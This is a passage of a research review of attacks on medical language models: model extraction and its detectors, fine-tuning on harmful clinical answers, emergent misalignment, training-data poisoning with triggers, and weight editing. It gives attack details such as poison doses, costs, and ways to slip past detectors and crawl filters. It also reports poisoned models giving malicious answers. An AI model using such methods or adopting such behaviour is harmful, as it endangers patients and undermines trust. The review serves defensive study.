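Jahan and Sun propose a detector called DistillGuard++ that would look for suspicious patterns in users' queries and use special test questions to identify copied models. They describe it as effective but report no test of it.

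Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, did test a detector. A single query from a copier can look perfectly normal, so their method examines 1,500 queries at a time. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the recent queries X with a sample of past traffic Y:

$$\text{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

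The function k is close to 1 for two queries with similar meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and the bars denote averages over pairs. If both sets contain the same mix of questions, queries are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is about zero. The detector raises an alarm when the result exceeds 95% of the results from comparing normal traffic with itself, so the service's owner needs no examples of attacks.

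Across 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, the detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal batches. It caught 59.0% of batches in which 5% of the queries came from an attacker, 93.7% when the share was 10%, and all of them when it was 25% or more. In the one medical combination, it caught 46.7% of batches when the share was 5% and all of them when it was 10%.

An attacker who kept 48,000 queries to 5% of the traffic would have to spread them over 640 batches. At the medical detection rate, the owner would get about 300 alarms, compared with about two from the same amount of normal traffic. The attacker could hide better by sending queries more slowly, but Liu and colleagues did not test shares below 5%.

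An attacker can also choose queries that look more like normal traffic. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a classifier of film reviews, detection at 5% fell from 84% to 70%, but the surrogate's agreement with the victim also fell, from 78% to 70%. The detector's more serious weakness is that it needs clean past traffic. When 5% of the queries in the reference sample came from an attacker, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7%. Jahan and Sun's queries came partly from exam collections, so they might also look entirely normal on a service popular with medical students.

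### Giving the attacker less useful answers

Dai and Dong's defence, Knowledge Trap, is designed to waste the attacker's queries. It checks for long questions, words such as "define" and "explain", and sustained activity. Once a session looks suspicious, it adds to each answer a sentence about an obsolete or obscure topic, such as a historical theory of disease. Some attackers choose their next questions from the topics in earlier answers, so the added sentences lead them into a network of 1,500 such topics, where the answers are true but of little use to a modern medical model.

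With a budget of 500 queries, this defence lowered the surrogate's agreement with GPT-4.1 on MedQA from 62.3% to 54.1%. With 1,000 queries, it lowered agreement from 68.5% to 57.2%, which is less than an attacker achieved with 500 queries and no defence. None of the 8,242 benchmark questions used to represent ordinary users' queries triggered the trap.

But the trap has almost no effect on an attacker who uses a fixed list of questions, as Jahan and Sun did. Splitting the queries among 20 sessions also reduced the loss of agreement to 1.1 percentage points.

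The sampling defence by Diao and colleagues groups questions by meaning and gives each group a fixed series of random seeds, shared by all accounts. These seeds are the numbers that determine a model's random word choices. Each account's first question in a group uses the first seed, its second uses the second, and so on. A user with one account still gets varied answers, but an attacker who asks similar questions from 50 accounts gets many near-duplicates, which are poor training data.

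In a test on school maths, Llama-3.1 8B answered 43.6% of the problems correctly before training. Training on a larger model's ordinary answers raised this to 73.4%, while training on answers protected by the defence raised it to only 62.7%. The attacker still got almost two thirds of the improvement. The defence does nothing against someone who uses a single account. It also would not have affected Jahan and Sun's queries, which used a temperature of zero, though a service could prevent that by not letting users choose the temperature.

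### Evidence of theft outside the laboratory

Jahan and Sun attacked an open model as an experiment, and they describe no theft of a clinical model in use. The real-world allegations come from companies that sell general-purpose models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using its model Claude to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

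These are accusations by companies against their competitors. TechInformed reported that none of the three developers had publicly responded to Anthropic at the time of publication. Anthropic acknowledges that training one model on another's answers is common and legitimate, but it complains that the developers broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Diao and colleagues, summarising Anthropic's report, say the developers targeted a few valuable abilities, including reasoning, coding and the use of software tools.

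The alleged campaigns were far larger than the attack on Meditron, but each account averaged only about 670 exchanges. At that rate, an attacker could send Jahan and Sun's 48,000 questions with just 72 accounts.

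## Fine-tuning a medical language model on harmful answers

Jahan and Sun's copy of Meditron gave more unsafe answers than the original, though nobody had deliberately trained it on harmful ones. An attacker can also write harmful answers and train a model to give them. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared this attack with a prompt attack on the same patient notes. The final version, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (*Nature Communications*, October 2025), added newer models. Both attacks aim at the same wrong answers, so the study shows how altering the model differs from altering its input.

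### Two attacks on the same patient notes

The team used 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from critical-care patients at a Boston hospital. GPT-4 summarised the notes, reducing their average length from 4,042 tokens to 696. They used 1,000 notes for training and 200 for testing.

The researchers gave the models three tasks for each patient: advising whether the patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine, suggesting a diagnosis and a drug, and listing the tests needed for a diagnosis. For each task, they wrote an ordinary instruction and a malicious addition, which told the model to argue against the vaccine, prescribe two drugs that are dangerous together, or request a fixed list of scans.

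In the prompt attack, the model receives malicious instructions along with each patient's note. Yang and colleagues have in mind an attacker who builds a medical application on someone else's model and gives it hidden instructions. A reviewer for Nature Communications doubted that conflicting instructions count as an adversarial attack. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the researchers replied that users of such an application can neither see nor change the instructions.

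In the fine-tuning attack, each training example pairs an ordinary instruction and a patient's note with the harmful answer a model gave when malicious text was added to the prompt. The example leaves out the malicious text, so the fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to ordinary prompts. The attacker can then offer the altered weights to others as a useful medical model.

The harmful answers include reasons. One might describe how the vaccine could worsen the patient's existing illness, which is harder to dismiss than a bare refusal to recommend it. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate at distinguishing clean answers from malicious ones. Guessing would be about 50% accurate, so the figure probably means that GPT-4 recognised fewer than 1% of the malicious answers.

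The main comparison covers GPT-4o, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3.3 70B, Vicuna 13B and PMC-Llama 13B, a version of Llama adapted to medicine. The team fine-tuned the GPT models through Microsoft's Azure service and the others with a form of LoRA that compresses the fixed weights to save memory. Llama-2 7B and PMC-Llama each needed only one GPU for fine-tuning.

### What happened to GPT-4o

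The table shows how often GPT-4o made each recommendation for the test patients.

| GPT-4o | Vaccine | Dangerous drug combination | Ultrasound | CT | X-ray | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.06% | 1.00% | 43.28% | 64.18% | 60.20% | 29.85% |
| Prompt attack | 6.47% | 61.19% | 93.53% | 90.05% | 89.55% | 93.53% |
| Fine-tuned on clean answers | 99.50% | 0.50% | 49.50% | 75.00% | 71.50% | 45.50% |
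| Fine-tuned on poisoned answers | 20.40% | 60.20% | 97.01% | 92.04% | 98.01% | 97.01% |

The two attacks did similar damage. The prompt attack was better at discouraging vaccination, and fine-tuning produced slightly more requests for every test.

Jahan and Sun's experiment lacked a control like the model trained on clean answers. Clean training made GPT-4o recommend the vaccine more often, so poisoned training lowered the rate by 79 percentage points relative to this control, compared with 68 points relative to the baseline. Poisoned training raised the rate of recommending MRI scans by 67 points over the baseline, but clean training accounts for about 16 of those points.

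However, the control models' answers also changed, because they were fine-tuned on clean answers. Those answers apparently came from GPT-4, which recommended the vaccine to every test patient, so clean fine-tuning taught other models to answer more like GPT-4. Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine to 7.96% of patients before fine-tuning and to 86.57% after clean fine-tuning. After poisoned fine-tuning, it recommended the vaccine to 2.49%, which is about 5.5 percentage points lower than before fine-tuning but 84 points lower than the control.

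The table counts every recommendation, whether or not it was a mistake. Some of these patients did need a CT scan, and Yang and colleagues didn't ask doctors which ones. The rates show that the attacker can steer the model, but not how many patients would have had a needless test. The researchers did find some clear errors when they read the answers, such as suggesting MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

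### How the study defines success

The study also reports attack success rates, counting an attack as successful when it alters "a positive prediction in the baseline". This definition is clear for vaccination, where the model stops recommending the vaccine to a patient, but less clear for drugs and tests, where the attacker wants the model to recommend additional ones.

One result in the 2024 version suggests how the calculation works. The success rate for X-rays with Llama-2 70B was 52.4%. The model recommended an X-ray to 47.76% of patients after clean training and to 75.12% after poisoned training. If c is the first rate and a is the second, then

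$$\frac{a-c}{1-c} = \frac{0.7512-0.4776}{1-0.4776} = 0.524$$

The success rate therefore seems to be the rise divided by the largest possible rise. A success rate of 52% here means that 27 more patients in every 100 got the recommendation. The same rise from a baseline near zero would give a success rate of only about 27%, so success rates are hard to compare across tasks and models.

### A model that resists the prompt but not the training

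The two attacks had similar success on most models, but not on PMC-Llama.

| PMC-Llama 13B | Vaccine | Dangerous drug combination | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36.00% | 2.50% | 6.50% |
| Prompt attack | 11.94% | 11.44% | 16.92% |
| Fine-tuned on clean answers | 88.56% | 1.49% | 28.36% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned answers | 2.49% | 74.13% | 87.06% |

(The journal prints the last figure as 7.06%, but its confidence interval runs from 82.09% to 91.04%, and the 2024 version has 87.06%.)

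Yang and colleagues found that PMC-Llama was poor at following instructions, which they attribute to its medical fine-tuning. It often failed to follow the malicious instructions added to a prompt, just as it often failed at the ordinary task. Malicious fine-tuning doesn't depend on the model's ability to follow instructions, because the model learns the harmful answers from examples. A model's resistance to malicious prompts is therefore not evidence that it would resist malicious training.

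The prompt attack also depended more on the kind of patient than fine-tuning did. Yang and colleagues tried both attacks on 200 patient summaries from PMC-Patients, a collection drawn from published case reports. They had designed the vaccine prompt for patients who were still in hospital or had just left. The PMC-Patients summaries often describe a completed recovery, and the prompt had limited success on them with GPT-4. The team concludes that prompt attacks may be less widely effective than fine-tuning for some tasks.

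Newer models were no safer. After poisoned training, Llama-3.3 70B recommended the dangerous combination to 94.53% of patients, compared with 80.60% for Llama-2 70B.

### Did the attack use a trigger?

The paper's experiments used no backdoor trigger, although its introduction describes backdoors. The researchers trained and tested the models with the same ordinary instructions, and the poisoned models gave harmful answers to most patients.

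This makes the attack easier to notice than a backdoor. A hospital that asked the poisoned GPT-4o about 20 typical patients would see it recommend the vaccine for about four of them. A backdoored model would pass the same check unless one of the notes contained the trigger.

The lack of a trigger may also explain why the attack needed so much poisoned data. Yang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of clean and poisoned answers, and harmful recommendations rose as the poisoned share increased. The effect levelled off at about 75% poisoned examples for CT scans and X-rays, but kept growing up to 100% for vaccination and ultrasound.

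Suppose a share q of the training answers is harmful and nothing in the patients' notes indicates which ones. If the model gives a harmful answer with probability p, its average loss on that choice is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Training loss is lowest when the model gives harmful answers at the same rate as the dataset, so a model that fits a dataset with 10% harmful answers should give them about 10% of the time. A trigger removes this limit, because the model can learn one behaviour for inputs with the trigger and another for the rest. In Chang and colleagues' heart-rhythm experiment, poisoning 5% of the data was enough to make the trigger work almost every time.

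Yang and colleagues give a different explanation, that complex medical tasks need more poisoned data than general ones, and they presented this to the reviewers as a new finding. But they tested no general task for comparison, and the earlier attacks they contrast with their own used triggers.

How much the poisoned share of the data matters depends on the attacker. A reviewer called the fine-tuning attack somewhat unrealistic because the attacker would have to replace the whole training set or swap the model in use. The researchers answered that an attacker could fine-tune an existing model privately and distribute the result. Such an attacker can poison all of the fine-tuning data, so the danger is real for hospitals that download models from strangers. The study is much weaker evidence of danger from an insider who can alter only a few records in a hospital's own dataset.

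### Medical exams barely notice

Yang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on three standard sets of medical questions. They trained two models for each task, one on clean answers and one on poisoned answers.

| Training task | Answers | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Clean | 81.93% | 73.58% | 64.30% |
| Vaccination | Poisoned | 78.87% | 69.88% | 62.30% |
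| Prescribing | Clean | 80.83% | 73.06% | 67.70% |
| Prescribing | Poisoned | 80.20% | 71.72% | 61.20% |
| Tests | Clean | 80.20% | 72.36% | 61.60% |
| Tests | Poisoned | 81.46% | 72.70% | 64.30% |

The vaccination model's score fell 3.7 points on MedMCQA, and the prescribing model's fell 6.5 points on PubMedQA. Both drops are more than three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, and the researchers overstate the similarity slightly when they describe the scores as at the same level. The model trained to request needless tests scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three exams.

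A hospital still couldn't use these scores to identify the poisoned models. The three clean models differ from one another by up to 6.1 points on PubMedQA, almost as much as the largest drop after poisoning, and a hospital that downloads a model has no clean version of it for comparison. The exams also contain few questions like the ones the attacker changed. A model can correctly answer an exam question about drug interactions and still include a dangerous pair of drugs in a patient's medication list.

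### Looking for the attack in the weights

Yang and colleagues looked for traces of the attack in the LoRA matrices, A and B. They compared versions of Llama-3.3 70B trained with 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned answers and recorded the largest absolute values in the matrices. These values tended to be larger in models trained with a higher share of poisoned answers, especially in the B matrices.

A reviewer objected that the three distributions were too similar to be useful and that nobody knows what size the weights ought to be. The reviewer also rejected the argument that harmful training should produce larger weights, since weight size depends on the data and the course of training. The researchers kept the analysis but acknowledged that a single model's weights are hard to judge without a baseline. An attacker may also merge the LoRA weights into the main model before releasing it, which leaves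 no separate matrices to inspect.

They then tried to weaken the attack by shrinking the weights. Their formula replaces each weight x with

$$x\,(1-\alpha e^{-x})$$

They set α to 0.004 for the A matrices and 0.008 for the B matrices to make the weights resemble those of a clean model, and tried half and double those values. In the best case, the attack's success rate for X-rays fell from 100% to 72%. In the 2024 version, which used Llama-2 70B, it fell from 52.4% to 24.8%. The method was less effective on the tasks where the attack was strongest.

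The formula is supposed to shrink large weights more than small ones. As printed, it shrinks nearly all of them by the same proportion, because LoRA weights are usually close to zero and e⁻ˣ is then close to 1. With α = 0.008, a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.00992. Such a large effect on X-ray recommendations is surprising for a change of less than 1%, so the printed formula may differ from the one the researchers used.

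### Rewording the question

A reviewer suggested paraphrasing as another defence. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the prompts before the attacked models answered them. The table shows the average change in attack success across all tasks, in percentage points.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attack | −33.37 | −5.65 |
| Fine-tuning | −42.65 | −16.87 |
| Fine-tuning on reworded prompts | −10.46 | +1.08 |

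The defence worked much better on GPT-4o, perhaps because GPT-4o also did the rewording. An attacker can avoid most of the defence's effect by including reworded prompts in the training data, as the last row shows.

The result also suggests that the shift caused by poisoned fine-tuning was not fully general. Every training example for a task used the same instruction, and GPT-4o seems to have partly tied the harmful behaviour to that wording. The instruction therefore worked a little like a trigger, but it was not secret, because every honest user of the system would supply it.

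### From bad medical advice to robbing banks

Yang and colleagues looked for harm only in the three medical tasks. Other researchers have found that training on bad advice in one field can make a model behave badly in unrelated ones, which they call emergent misalignment. The effect became widely known in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

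In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and then asked it 44 questions on various subjects. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

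Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers made it misaligned in all eight fields, while fine-tuning it on correct answers to the same questions did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so checking training data for glaring errors could miss harmful examples.

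Ten of the 44 questions were about health, so a model trained on bad health advice could score badly on them simply by doing what it had learned. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) avoids this problem by counting only misaligned answers outside the field of the training data, which was bad medical advice, dangerous sports advice or risky financial advice. Before fine-tuning, the researchers removed parameters they had linked to misbehaviour in one field, and this often reduced the misalignment caused by training in another. Bad medical advice therefore seems to act partly on parameters that also affect behaviour outside medicine.

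### How often it happens

Misalignment rates vary widely between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on medical data made the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 give misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on reckless medical advice. They tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and the pursuit of power, and a grading model scored the completions. All 12 became significantly more misaligned, whereas training on insecure code had that effect in only 28% of the team's runs. Seven of the 12 medically trained models also became less truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

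The paper's main argument is that developers can avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early, but this did not work for the medical data. With code, the models had usually learned most of the task before they became misaligned. With medical advice, they became misaligned after only 38.6% of their progress on the task, and none could reach 90% without becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein think this is because reckless advice to patients is close in meaning to the test's questions about harm and safety. The 100% figure may therefore be partly due to the choice of test. The models lost truthfulness later, and early stopping prevented this in four of six cases.

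Better pretraining doesn't seem to prevent harmful fine-tuning from making a model misaligned. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different pretraining all became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, even those that had behaved much better beforehand.

The effect did not appear in every experiment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports negligible misalignment in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B after training them on equal parts bad medical advice and ordinary conversation. The paper attributes this to the ordinary conversation suppressing misalignment. That may be right, but small models often show little misalignment even when no ordinary conversation is mixed in.

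### How many bad examples does it take?

Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of subtly wrong health answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong, compared with 75% for code.

They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found a "toxic persona" feature that responds strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The feature also gave an early warning sign. It was clearly more active after training on data with only 5% wrong health answers, although the model still passed the misalignment test.

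In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad advice about careers, cars and education. The full set of 5,900 bad career answers made a 7-billion-parameter model misaligned in about 45% of its responses. Training on 295 of those answers (5%) produced about the same rate, though it ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which answers the researchers chose. In each case, the training data contained only bad advice. An attacker who trains a model privately may therefore need only a few hundred examples, but someone who slips 295 bad answers into a large clean dataset may achieve much less.

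### Why the exam scores stay the same

These findings seem hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' exam results. If bad medical advice can damage a model so broadly, one might expect its medical scores to fall too.

Fine-tuning a medical model on harmful answers need not lower its exam scores, because the exams measure medical knowledge, while emergent misalignment concerns how the model uses it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. On this account, fine-tuning on wrong answers makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would give them, including those characters' other habits, without requiring it to lose any medical knowledge.

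The best evidence that a model's knowledge and behaviour can change independently comes from the EMERGE benchmark. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used it to test eight open models, each trained separately on each of 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on good answers to the same prompts. They excluded test questions from the same field as the training data and measured each change as a share of the largest possible increase. Yang and colleagues seem to have calculated their success rates the same way.

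The harmful training lowered the models' scores in science, mathematics and instruction-following by an average of 1.36 percentage points, while the controls gained 0.14. It also raised a combined measure of deception, false statements, flattery and discrimination by 0.261, compared with a fall of 0.023 in the controls. A developer who checked only the ability scores would have missed nearly all of the harm.

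Some newer models changed much less. Llama-3.3 70B, which Yang and colleagues also attacked, had an average rise of 0.306 across all eight kinds of misbehaviour. The rise was 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two most recent models. Domingues and colleagues warn that their LoRA training reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, so its small rise may not mean the model is resistant.

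Nobody has reported whether Yang and colleagues' poisoned models were misaligned outside medicine. Their training data was narrower than Wang and colleagues', with the same few instructions repeated over 1,000 patients, and this might have confined the harmful behavior to medicine. An attacker would probably prefer that, because a medical assistant that also recommends bank robbery will be noticed sooner than one that only discourages vaccination.

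Retraining can remove a model's conspicuous misbehaviour more easily than the narrow behaviour it was fine-tuned to produce. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and briefly trained it on correct health advice. Its misalignment score dropped to 0.5%, but it remained more likely to write insecure code than a model they had retrained on secure code. If medical models behave the same way, a poisoned model that a hospital retrained on good general data could stop behaving strangely but still give some of its bad prescribing advice.

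## Planting false medical facts in training text and in weights

Yang and colleagues changed a model's medical advice by fine-tuning it on harmful answers. An attacker can also try to make a model repeat a false medical fact by publishing false text that developers later collect for pretraining, or by changing a few weights in a finished model and passing it on. An attacker who publishes text doesn't need access to the model but can't be sure the text will reach it. Editing weights requires a copy of the model, and the attacker then has to get someone to use the altered version.

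### False articles in The Pile

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated planting false medical facts in The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to the technology news site TechSpot, these topics appear more than 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents.

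The researchers divided The Pile's sources into stable and vulnerable ones. Stable sources, such as PubMed's medical papers, have human moderators who check the content. Vulnerable sources, such as GitHub and the web pages in Common Crawl, accept text from almost anyone. The study found that 27.4% of The Pile's medical concepts come from vulnerable sources, according to the company Amplyfi. That share depends on debatable choices, such as counting Wikipedia as stable. The researchers did so because its editors police it, but they acknowledge that vandalism of a less popular article might escape notice.

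GPT-3.5 wrote 50,000 false articles for each of the three fields, for less than $100 per field. The team then trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one of them on clean text. For each of the other six, false articles about one field made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models produced more harmful text about the targeted topics and also about medical topics that the attack had not targeted.

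Those first attacks used a large amount of misinformation. At 1%, 31.4 billion training tokens include about 314 million tokens of misinformation, but 50,000 articles averaging 600 tokens contain only about 30 million. Training must therefore have repeated each article about ten times. If a developer removed exact duplicates, a real attacker would need many more articles to reach the same share.

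### What happened at 0.001%

The study's best-known result came from a much smaller amount of false text. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with false claims about vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. The replacement took 2,000 articles and cost $5.

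The quoted sentence could mean a relative increase of 4.8% or a rise of 4.8 percentage points. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information at this dose. If both figures describe the same model, the clean model's error rate was about 6.7% under the first reading and about 2% under the second.

The increase is almost certainly in percentage points, from 2% to 7%, rather than a relative increase from 6.7% to 7%. Alber and colleagues describe it as statistically significant, and they reviewed hundreds of passages by hand. About a hundred passages from each model would be enough to detect the larger rise, but detecting the smaller one would take more than 30,000 from each. If the increase is in percentage points, the attack roughly tripled the rate of harmful text, though more than nine in ten passages were still harmless.

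The models wrote these passages as continuations of short openings from the researchers, such as the name of a vaccine followed by "safety", rather than as replies to patients. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and had not learned to follow instructions, so the 7% rate is weak evidence of how often a finished medical assistant would mislead someone.

Alber and colleagues also estimated the cost of attacking a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Poisoning 0.001% of that data would take 20 million tokens, which they estimated as 40,000 articles costing under $100 to generate. The estimate assumes that the attacker needs to poison the same share of the data however large the dataset is, and it includes only the cost of writing the articles.

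### Unchanged exam scores and failed repairs

The poisoned models performed about as well as the clean ones on medical benchmarks, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. Those three also failed to expose Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned models. Language models sometimes favor an answer because of its position in the list, so the team averaged each model's choices over every order of the options.

The unchanged scores are somewhat weaker evidence than they look, because models of this size may score little better than chance on medical licensing questions, leaving little room for a drop.

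The team tried three ordinary repairs, and none significantly reduced the harmful text. They told the 4-billion-parameter model with 0.001% poison to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harm. They gave the same model relevant summaries from a collection of 23 million PubMed abstracts. They also fine-tuned a model with 0.1% poison on 16,407 medical questions and answers.

The first two tests may have understated how well the repairs worked. A model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may treat an instruction as more text to continue, and Alber and colleagues acknowledge that instruction-tuned models might respond differently. The attack had also added only about five harmful passages per hundred, so a small test could easily miss a partial improvement.

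### Checking the output against a knowledge graph

Since the repairs failed, the team built a filter that checks the medical claims in a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, relation and object, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". The team used a simplified version of BIOS, a graph built from PubMed papers. The simplified version has 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts.

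GPT-4 first extracts each medical claim from the passage and puts it into the same three-part form. A smaller language model then matches the terms to the closest ones in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". The filter flags the claim as potentially harmful if the graph doesn't contain the resulting fact.

Negative statements need an extra step because the graph records mostly positive relations. To check "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the filter searches for "aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke". It finds no match, then reverses the result because the original sentence contained "not", so the claim correctly passes.

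The table gives the filter's results. Recall is the share of harmful items the filter flagged, and precision is the share of flagged items that were harmful. F1 combines the two.

| Unit checked | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passages | 91.9% | 80.3% | 85.7% | 78.1% |
| Individual claims | 81% | 80% | 80% | 72% |

The filter's recall of 91.9% is impressive, but it also wrongly flagged 56% of the harmless passages, a rate that can be calculated from the four figures for passages. If a share π of the test passages was harmful, the filter missed 0.081π and wrongly flagged 0.225π. These add up to its 21.9% error rate, so π is about 0.71, and about 29% of the test passages were harmless.

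The false alarms would matter much more in practice, where most text is harmless. Suppose a model writes 1,000 passages, 70 of them harmful. At the rates above, the filter would catch 64 of the 70 but also flag about 520 of the 930 harmless ones. Only one alarm in nine would be real, and clinicians would probably learn to ignore them. The harmless passages in the test may have been unusually hard to classify, so the false alarm rate in a hospital could be lower.

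Most of the errors seem to come from extracting the claims. In a simulation that started with perfectly extracted claims, F1 was 99.3%. But the simulation's false claims were random recombinations of facts from the graph, limited to combinations the graph didn't contain, so the test was easy.

The filter treats a true claim as false if its graph lacks that claim, which could happen with a new drug. Using UMLS, an established medical vocabulary, as the graph gave worse results because it contained only about 11% of the true relationships in the test. The relations that Alber and colleagues list, such as "may treat" and "contraindication", don't appear to cover doses, so a tenfold overdose of the right drug might pass the filter.

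NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, says the filter works in nearly real time and is easy to run on consumer hardware, but the tested version sent text to GPT-4 through OpenAI's service. A hospital that cannot send patient information to an outside service would have to replace that step and measure the filter's accuracy again.

### Would the false articles reach the model?

Alber and colleagues put their articles directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to publish them and wait for someone to collect them as training data. According to NYU Langone, an attacker could hide an article in a web page's code, where visitors can't see it but a program that collects web pages might.

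Developers discard most of the text they collect, so publication doesn't guarantee inclusion. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments on other people's websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their comments into saved copies of the pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

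$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tries. Graf and colleagues stress that this is more pages than Wikipedia contributes to a modern training set.

The 0.13% rate is a serious obstacle for an attacker copying the vaccine experiment. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. At that length, an attacker would need 20,000 surviving comments to plant one million tokens, and would have to try about 15 million pages to get them. A website owner could publish full articles on their own site instead, but the developer's filters would still apply.

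The same researchers also tested whether such text changes a model's preferences. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text favouring one company over a rival. One pair of rivals was the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna. Poisoning 0.001% to 0.1% of the training tokens shifted the models towards the favoured company. Instruction tuning on clean data removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%.

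That result is a reason for caution about the 0.001% figure from Alber and colleagues, whose main tests used models without instruction tuning. It isn't conclusive, because a bias toward one vaccine maker is different from a false claim about vaccine safety, and because Alber and colleagues tried fine-tuning and it did not remove the harm.

### A fixed number of documents, with a trigger

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that for one kind of attack, the share of training data that the attacker poisons hardly matters. If an attack does require a fixed share, large models are harder to poison because they train on more text.

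Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger. The researchers used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained 72 models in all, three for each configuration.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

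This result and the vaccine study together don't show that 250 false articles could mislead any medical model. As in Yang and colleagues' mixtures of clean and poisoned answers, a false claim without a trigger has to compete with true ones, and true statements about vaccines appear throughout the training data.

For example, if an attacker adds 250 false documents about a drug to a training set that has 10,000 true ones, 2.4% of the documents about the drug are false. A training set 20 times larger with the same mix of topics would have 200,000 true documents about the drug, and the same 250 would make up 0.12%. If the model's belief depends on this proportion, the attacker needs more documents as the dataset grows. In either case, no true documents contradict what the model learns about the trigger.

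By this reasoning, obscure topics would be the easiest to poison. In The Pile, names of specific medications are among the rarest of the 60 topics, while depression, stroke and blood pressure are among the most common. None of these experiments tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough to plant a false medical fact. Graf and colleagues fixed the poison's share of tokens, not the number of documents.

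Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A second backdoor made the model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text slowly weakened it.

### How a layer stores a fact

An attacker with access to a model's weights can plant a false fact directly, without competing against millions of true sentences in the training text. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) changed individual medical facts by editing one weight matrix. They imagined an attacker who downloads an open model, edits it and uploads it again for hospitals or other developers to use.

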